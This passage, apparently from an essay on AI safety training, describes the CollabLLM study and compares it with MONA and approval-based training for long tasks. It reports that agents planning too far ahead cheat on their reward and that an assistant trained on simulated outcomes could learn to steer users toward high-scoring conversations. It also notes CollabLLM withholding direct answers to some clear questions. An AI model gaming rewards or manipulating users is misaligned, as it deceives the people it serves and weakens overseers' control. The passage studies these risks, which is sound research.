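Other researchers want assistants to look further ahead. People often start with a vague request, and an assistant that learns from ratings of each reply tends to guess what they mean and answer immediately. A clarifying question may irritate the user but lead to a better result.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to take this into account. For each possible reply, a second model played the user and continued the conversation for up to three more turns. The reply's reward was the expected score of the whole conversation:

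**task success + engagement − a penalty for length**

A third model scored engagement, and the penalty depended on how much text the user had to read and write. The next table compares the trained model with the original and with a version given only an instruction to ask questions.

| Measure | Original | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
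| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers in mathematics | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

CollabLLM scored an average of 18.5 percent higher across the three tasks than the version told to ask questions, though its success rates in code and mathematics were still low. Its conversations also contained less text.

Training on immediate rewards gave worse results than this method on the document task. One example shows why. A simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code immediately, including steps the user hadn't requested, while another first asked what the user wanted. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the first reply, but the reward for the whole conversation was higher for the second, which led to code that passed every test.

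In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI's help, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 percent compared with the original model. CollabLLM's ratings rose later in the conversation, while the original model's fell. Some users complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. In a separate test on short texts, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of ambiguous questions, compared with 16 percent for the original model. But it also failed to answer 28 percent of the clear questions directly, up from 10 percent.

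Unlike MONA, CollabLLM rewards a reply for what happens afterwards in a simulation. This resembles one of the least safe ways to construct approval in Farquhar and colleagues' list. An assistant trained this way could learn to steer the simulated user towards conversations that score well. It has little opportunity to do so when planning only a few turns ahead, but it would have much more if it planned weeks ahead.

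### Tasks that last for days

None of these experiments used a task that lasted anywhere near days. MONA's language models acted in two steps, and its grid games lasted at most 50 steps. People's conversations in the CollabLLM study took about half an hour on average. Whether human foresight can replace an agent's patience on longer work is therefore still a matter of judgment.

Training on an overseer's approval can give more frequent feedback than training on outcomes, and this advantage grows with the length of the task. If a project takes two weeks, training on outcomes yields one result in that time, while an overseer who judges each hour of work can give 336 ratings. The outcome may not be a more reliable guide, since people can find it harder to spot a problem in two weeks' finished work than in a single step.

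The overseer's judgments don't have to be perfect, because training averages over many of them and random mistakes partly cancel out. Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval in the camera task and found that an agent could still learn the intended behavior, although it sometimes had to plan several steps ahead. If it planned too far ahead, it started cheating again. For a two-week project, a compromise might be to let the agent plan freely within each day and have people judge what that day's work will contribute later.

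Mistakes that overseers share are a harder problem. If no engineer understands why a rebuild would help, more ratings won't teach the agent to do it. Human foresight is therefore most likely to be enough for work whose steps experts can assess, such as repairing software or drafting a report, and least likely for research that depends on new ideas. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that a far more capable AI might need very short steps, because it could do serious damage in a long one.

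MONA therefore weakens Thornley's claim that less patient agents are less useful, at least where people can supply the missing foresight. The proposal to give an AI a very short half-life has no substitute for that foresight, so it sacrifices more of the AI's usefulness. But an AI that works alone for two weeks must still remember a plan and accept worse results early on in exchange for better ones later, even if it learned to do so from approval. If the critics are right that such thinking usually comes with long-term goals, success on long tasks would be a reason to doubt that the AI is still short-sighted.
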